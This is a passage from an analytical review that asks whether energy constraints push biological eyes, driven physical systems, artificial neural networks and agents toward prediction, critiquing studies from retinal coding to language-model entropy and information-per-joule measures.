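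*Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system* reports that a network of motion-sensitive neurons in the fly predicts its own input almost as well as possible 10 milliseconds after the fly begins an evasive manoeuvre. The paper suggests that this helps the fly control its flight. According to *Characterization of Predictive Behavior of a Retina by Mutual Information*, when a regularly flashing light stops, retinal ganglion cells in salamanders and mice respond at about the time the next flash should have come.

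Saving energy could also make the information an eye sends less predictive. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* describes two rival hypotheses about the retina. One is that it compresses the whole image efficiently, and the other is that it selects the features that help predict future images. Compression often leaves out whatever the receiver could infer. In the golden mean process, for example, a 0 always follows a 1, so a sender can omit that 0. This saves a third of the symbols, but the remaining symbols are fair coin tosses, so none of them helps predict the next one sent.

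Neuroscientists call this kind of compression "predictive coding", although Palmer and colleagues note that it requires discarding predictive information. Johnston, Seibel and colleagues (2019), in *A Retinal Circuit Generating a Dynamic Predictive Code for Oriented Features*, found a predictive coding circuit in the zebrafish retina that suppresses responses to common features and passes on the start of new ones. Such a circuit exploits regularities in the scene and may save energy by sending fewer signals, but a large amount of information about the future in its output would not show that it was working well.

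### Selection for efficiency

Energy use affects how animals evolve. Niven and colleagues compared photoreceptors from four species and found that those with a higher maximum information rate used disproportionately more energy. A fivefold increase in information rate came with a 25-fold increase in energy use. Their fitted curve implies that doubling the maximum rate takes about 3.2 times as much energy, though four species are too few to estimate this precisely. The cells with higher maximum rates also used more energy in the dark, so a photoreceptor that is better than the animal needs wastes energy even when it is not in use.

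Niven and colleagues argue that natural selection reduces photoreceptors' performance to the minimum that the animal's behaviour requires. This could explain why male blowflies' forward-facing photoreceptors, which view approaching objects, transmit more information than those facing sideways or backwards. In an extreme case, the mole rat *Spalax*, which lives underground, has lost much of the brain circuitry for vision.

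This is good evidence that selection favours efficiency but weak evidence that efficiency favours prediction. An animal that no longer needs to see saves energy by predicting less about what it would have seen. Niven and colleagues also measured responses to random flicker, which no cell could predict, so their results concern the energy needed for any information, predictive or not. Selection may well favour an eye that keeps the most useful information for the energy it uses, but only if the animal's way of life already requires it to catch prey or avoid predators.

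### Does driven matter favour waste?

Another line of research seems to point in the opposite direction. Physicists have long known that a flow of energy can create structures that speed up its own dissipation, such as the circulating currents in a heated pan of water. Jeremy England and his colleagues developed a statistical account of how matter under an external drive comes to organise itself, known as dissipative adaptation. A 2016 formula of theirs, which Kai Ueltzhöffer sets out in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, compares the chances that a system starting in state I will end up in state II or state III after a given time. The ratio of the two probabilities is the product of three factors:

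- exp(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the energy of II minus that of III;
- the probability of the reverse journey from II to I, divided by that from III to I;
- ⟨exp(−W_diss/kT)⟩ for journeys to III, divided by the same average for journeys to II.

If the first two factors equal 1, more dissipation makes an outcome more likely. For example, if every journey to II dissipates 3 kT and every journey to III dissipates 1 kT, the system is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to reach II as III.

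But dissipating more on average does not always make an outcome more likely. If half the journeys to II dissipate 10 kT and the other half nothing, the average rises to 5 kT, yet II becomes only 0.74 times as likely as III, because the exponential average gives most weight to the journeys that dissipate least. The formula's other two factors can also outweigh the third. The formula therefore does not imply that living things evolve to waste as much energy as possible, and it does not directly show whether they predict.

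Ueltzhöffer tries to reconcile dissipative adaptation with the idea that organisms become efficient. A structure that lives off a flow of energy has to extract enough work from the flow to maintain itself. As long as it does, the second law may favour its existence, because more energy dissipates with the structure than without it. One structure can then become the energy source for another, as when the Sun's light supports life on Earth or some living things feed on others.

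At each stage of the chain, less work is available, but maintaining a structure does not necessarily take less work. A structure that needs 9 units of work can survive at 9 per cent efficiency if 100 units are available, but needs 90 per cent efficiency if only 10 are. Ueltzhöffer concludes that structures far along the chain must be very efficient, even though the chain as a whole increases dissipation.

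This removes the apparent contradiction, since a system can waste little of the energy it takes in and still increase total energy dissipation. The step from efficiency to prediction is less secure, because it relies on the 2012 result about nostalgia, which a system can satisfy by storing nothing. Ueltzhöffer's proposed simulations would help by including an energy source that varies over time in a pattern, making it easier to use for a structure that encodes the pattern. Such a structure would benefit from predicting, much like a device that extracts work from a patterned tape. The paper presents the argument in words and reports no simulations, so it does not test whether predictive structures would form under these conditions.

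## Artificial networks and agents under energy limits

Artificial networks allow a more direct test than living cells because researchers can penalize a network's activity and then check whether it predicts. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) did this in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*. In a recurrent network, each unit's output feeds back to the other units at the next time step.

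### Networks that cancel their input

Each network had 784 units, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit. It received ten images in a row, always in counting order from a random starting digit, with 0 following 9. The handwriting varied from image to image. At each step, a unit added its pixel's brightness, x, to the feedback from the other units, p. It output the sum if it was positive and zero otherwise.

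Training adjusted only the feedback connections, to minimize the average size of this sum, |x + p|. Ali and colleagues call the sum the preactivation and use it to stand for the two largest uses of energy in the mammalian cortex, firing and sending signals across synapses. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, feedback of −0.8 brings the sum to zero. But the feedback depends only on earlier images, so the network has to predict a pixel to cancel it.

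After training, the networks inhibited the shape of the coming digit, more precisely as they saw more of the sequence. About 17 units in each network, mostly near the dark edges of the image, kept track of the sequence. When the researchers disabled these units, energy use still fell between the first and second images but then stopped falling. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. Networks trained on ten classes of colour photographs in a fixed order gave similar results, with an average of about two such units each.

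Ali and colleagues accept that, in this set-up, there is little or no difference between minimising energy and predicting the input. The penalty |x + p| is the error of the prediction −p. Their stronger result is that the network developed separate units for predicting and for signalling errors during training, even though the penalty does not specify how the network should make its predictions.

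They also trained networks with a penalty on outputs alone. A unit whose pixel has a brightness of 0.8 is silent whether its feedback is −0.8 or −5, so this penalty does not favor precise feedback. These networks learned blurred inhibition that did not improve over the sequence. Their units were less active, but their strong inhibitory connections raised total energy use. Adding a penalty on connection strength brought energy use close to that of the predictive networks, although the inhibition was still broad. This is the closest the experiment came to a null result, because these networks saved a similar amount of energy without predicting precisely.

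Even the preactivation penalty does not reward all predictive information. Suppose a unit receives the golden mean process as its input. Without memory, the best feedback is zero, and the average penalty is 1/3. A network that remembers the last symbol has no penalty after a 1, but its average penalty after a 0 is 1/2, whatever the feedback, so its overall average is still 1/3. The memory holds 0.252 bits about the next symbol but does not lower the penalty, because 0 is still as good a guess as any, and the activity needed to hold the memory would add to the penalty. But if the input alternates between 0 and 1, memory can reduce the input's average penalty from 1/2 to zero.

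Ali and colleagues gave their networks predictable input and fixed the connections from the pixels so that the networks could not save energy by learning to ignore the images. If those connections had been adjustable, a network could have reduced its penalty to zero by shutting out its input, like the two-state system with no energy gap. They left unpredictable input, such as random noise, for future work.

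### Eye movements and spiking networks

Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, applied the same penalty to a harder problem. When the eyes jump to a new point, the image on the retina changes abruptly, but the brain can use its copy of the movement command to predict what will come into view. Their network received patches of natural photographs in an order generated by a model of human gaze, along with the direction and length of each jump.

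The network learned to inhibit the patch that was about to appear. It had a lower penalty than simpler strategies, such as inhibiting the average patch or repeating the previous one. The penalty rose when the researchers shuffled the jumps, and a network trained without information about the jumps also did worse.

The network had learned to add up successive jumps to track its position in the photograph. A linear readout of its activity accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in horizontal position and 93 per cent in vertical position. When the researchers disabled the 22 of the 4,096 units that contributed most to this readout, the network's inhibition matched the current patch instead of the next one, and its penalty rose. Disabling 22 units at random had no notable effect. Networks trained to identify objects, or to recognise patches from the same scene, used more energy and did not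 develop this record of position.

Nortmann and colleagues also fixed the input, so the network could not filter it out or shut down. The gaze model determined every movement, so the network could not influence what input it received.

In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) trained a network to classify handwritten digits. Its units send brief pulses, as neurons do, and each has one compartment for signals from the layer below and another for feedback from the layer above. During training, they penalized voltage differences between the two compartments. The penalty reduced the number of pulses but raised the error rate from 1.83 to 2.41 per cent. A larger penalty further reduced both pulses and accuracy.

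To test for prediction, the researchers removed the image and fixed the network's output at a particular digit. A decoder could reconstruct that digit from the penalised network's activity, but it recovered nothing specific to the digit from the activity of a network without the penalty.

The experiment used static images, so it shows that the network can fill in missing input from context, but not that it can forecast. The penalty also comes close to rewarding this result directly, because it is lowest when the feedback matches the input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a penalty that only counted pulses might not have had the same effect. In their network, feedback excites the units whose input it predicts, whereas in Ali and colleagues' networks it inhibits them. Each arrangement lowers the penalty that the researchers chose, so the form of prediction depends on how they define energy.

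None of these energy measures includes the energy used in training. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, a 2022 review, similarly notes that theories of efficient coding in the brain often leave out how the brain learns what input to expect.

### Energy and error in digital hardware

In all three experiments, energy is a number that the researchers calculate. A computer simulating Ali and colleagues' network multiplies the same matrices and uses about the same energy whether a unit's preactivation is 0.1 or 5. Poor predictions therefore raise the penalty in training but have little effect on the computer's energy use.

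The same applies to an ordinary language model. It runs much the same calculation to choose each token (a word or part of a word), whether the choice turns out to be right or wrong. Some digital hardware does waste energy on errors, such as the many processors that predict which instructions will come next and discard the work if the prediction is wrong. But a false answer from a language model need not cause the processor to mispredict its instructions.

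*Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (Gamal Eldin, 2026) calls this separation of energy from error "thermodynamic decoupling". Gamal Eldin defines a system as decoupled if the entropy of its output is statistically independent of its accuracy, given the hardware's temperature, power and design. For a language model, this entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so low entropy means high confidence. Gamal Eldin treats this definition as equivalent to saying that the energy used per operation does not rise with error.

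A model could meet the second condition but not the first. It could be less confident whenever it was likely to be wrong and still use the same energy for every token.

Gamal Eldin also offers a proof that entropy cannot reflect whether a question goes beyond what the model has learned. He points out that the model's weights, the text it has been given and a setting called the sampling temperature completely determine the entropy, and that none of these measures error. But the text includes the question, so the entropy can differ between easy and hard questions. His reasoning would also imply that an image classifier cannot tell cats from dogs, because its weights and the image completely determine its output.

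His evidence comes from three of Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini and the largest of the three Llama models, which has 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Questions | Mean entropy (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Textbook physics | 0.091 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama | Physics with altered laws | 0.103 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama | Physics with extreme alterations | 0.102 | 1 of 6 |
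| GPT-4o-mini | School arithmetic | 0.172 | 950 of 1,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medium competition mathematics | 0.167 | 819 of 1,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hard competition mathematics | 0.186 | 618 of 1,000 |

Accuracy varied much more across categories than entropy did, so average entropy was a poor guide to a category's difficulty. But Gamal Eldin counted entropy as flat if it varied by less than 0.10 nats, a threshold about as large as the Llama model's entropy. With six questions per category, his tests could also have missed large differences. In the larger experiment, entropy was highest for the hardest questions, and he reports no significance test for that difference.

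The comparison is also between categories, not between right and wrong answers to similar questions, so it cannot support his claim that entropy doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Averaging over every token in an answer could hide uncertainty at the few tokens that matter.

Gamal Eldin cites a figure of about 400 watts for a graphics processor and says the power draw does not depend on whether the output is true. This is plausible given how such processors work, but he did not measure energy, so his experiments do not test it. His broader claim, that decoupling makes a model's confidence uninformative, remains unproven.

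He proposes building hardware in which larger errors trigger updates that use more energy. The extra energy use would improve predictions only if some process changed the system to reduce it. Unless the system had to keep working, that process could also save energy by shutting the system down.

### Csaky's hypothesis

In February 2026, Csaky hypothesized that an agent will be "driven toward better prediction and selective control" if it must keep interacting with its environment to remain viable, its senses and actions are coarse or noisy, and it uses resources to act, maintain its memory and frequently update its policy. The first condition is meant to rule out shutting down as a way to save energy. He expects prediction and selective control to reduce wasted computation and the need to keep adjusting to new observations.

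Csaky uses "plasticity" to mean the influence of observations on actions. He proposes to measure it as the information that observations so far give about each action beyond what earlier actions give, summed over time. A high value can also mean that the agent is responding well, so he would count the agent's learning updates too.

Finding that tighter constraints "merely collapse behavior" without improving prediction or selective control would count against the hypothesis. For example, an agent penalized more for each action might just act less.

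A small example shows how the energy needed for sensing and memory can decide between these outcomes. Suppose a signal has two equally common values and changes with probability 0.1 at each step. At every step, the agent must choose the action that matches the signal. Looking at the signal takes 1 unit of energy, and relying on a memory of its last observed value takes 0.3 units per step. The table gives the average total per step.

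| Cost of a mistake | Looks at every step | Looks at every other step and remembers | Never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.05 | 4 |

Relying on prediction is the best of these strategies only in the middle row. The agent does best to ignore the signal when the penalty for mistakes is small, and to check every time when the penalty is large.

Raising the penalty for using resources can push the agent toward prediction or toward collapse. In the bottom row, raising the penalty for looking to 1.2 makes it worthwhile to predict on every other step. In the middle row, quadrupling the penalties for looking and remembering makes it best never to look. Having to keep interacting is therefore not enough to make an agent predict. A fair test of the hypothesis would have to specify in advance which penalties should lead to prediction and which to collapse.

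Csaky's paper is a working draft that proposes experiments but reports no results. He would start with simple grid worlds, in which researchers can blur or delay what an agent senses and limit its actions. Later experiments would use interactive puzzles and penalize the agent for each token it observes, produces or uses to deliberate. Csaky accepts that tokens and computing operations are imperfect measures of physical energy.

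Csaky's full objective also rewards an agent directly for improving its predictions. He claims that the costs alone may be enough to make an agent predict, so researchers would have to remove that reward to test his hypothesis. The network experiments do not test it, because the networks could not act and their penalties already favoured accurate feedback. An agent that acts might also face the conflict between prediction and work that Fiderer and colleagues found.

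To support the hypothesis, Csaky cites Still and colleagues, Friston, and Ortega and Braun. He says their arguments link "predictive state representations" to energy efficiency, but none of their theories is about such representations in the strict sense.

### Information per joule

Several recent papers propose ways to compare how efficiently agents turn energy into knowledge or control. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, suggest two measures. The first concerns learning:

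I(W_after; Z | W_before) / energy used,

where W is the agent's internal state and Z describes the particular environment it is in. It gives the number of new bits about the environment that the agent gains per joule. The second divides the agent's empowerment by the energy its actions are expected to use. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's actions could carry about its later observations. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight different observations has an empowerment of three bits.

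If an agent reuses its memory, Landauer's bound limits learning to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat at 300 K. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that this limit disappears if the calculation leaves out the energy needed to prepare blank memory. An agent that receives blank memory can copy information about its environment into that memory while releasing arbitrarily little heat, if it works slowly enough.

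For ordinary text, nobody can specify Z, so Takahashi and Hayashi use compression instead. In their example, a language model with 1 billion parameters needs 0.45 fewer bits per token to encode a text than one with 410 million. Over a billion tokens, this saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits. They estimate that training the larger model took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, which gives 0.1 bits saved per extra joule. This ratio is proportional to the length of the text, so 100 billion tokens would give 10 bits per joule for the same two models.

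Their measure of learning counts all information about the environment equally, whether or not the agent needs it. Empowerment measures what an agent could do with its body and surroundings, but not how well it chooses its actions.

Djordjevic proposes dividing the useful information an agent gains by the work dissipated in learning it. He counts information as useful only if it is about future conditions that matter to the agent's survival or goals. In his example, one agent learns a rule that determines the right action, while another memorises the same rule along with an irrelevant detail. Both gain one useful bit, but he assigns the first agent 16 kT ln 2 of dissipation and the second 24 kT ln 2, so the first is 50 per cent more efficient. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero however capable it is, so Djordjevic measures capability separately. Estimating useful information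 outside such simple examples remains an open problem.

His definition also excludes any information already contained in the agent's observations from the current episode, so it captures knowledge from earlier experience but misses short-term memory. For example, a device that remembers only the last symbol of the golden mean process would have no useful information, even though its memory is the best possible for predicting the process.

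In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) measure how much a model improves its predictions per unit of resource when its environment changes. For example, a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them predicts well in a field but badly on a beach, and the extra bits it needs to encode its errors lower its score. The resource can be parameters or computation instead of energy, so two models can score differently while using the same amount of energy. The main measure also leaves out control, because Dittrich and Kinne formulate it for systems that predict without acting.

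They argue that limited resources create strong pressure towards predictive compression, but they restrict this claim to systems that persist by regulating themselves in uncertain surroundings. They exclude systems that survive by replicating quickly, being physically stable or using other means that do not involve prediction. Their argument may help explain which predictions such a self-regulating system should make, but they already assume that the system survives by predicting.
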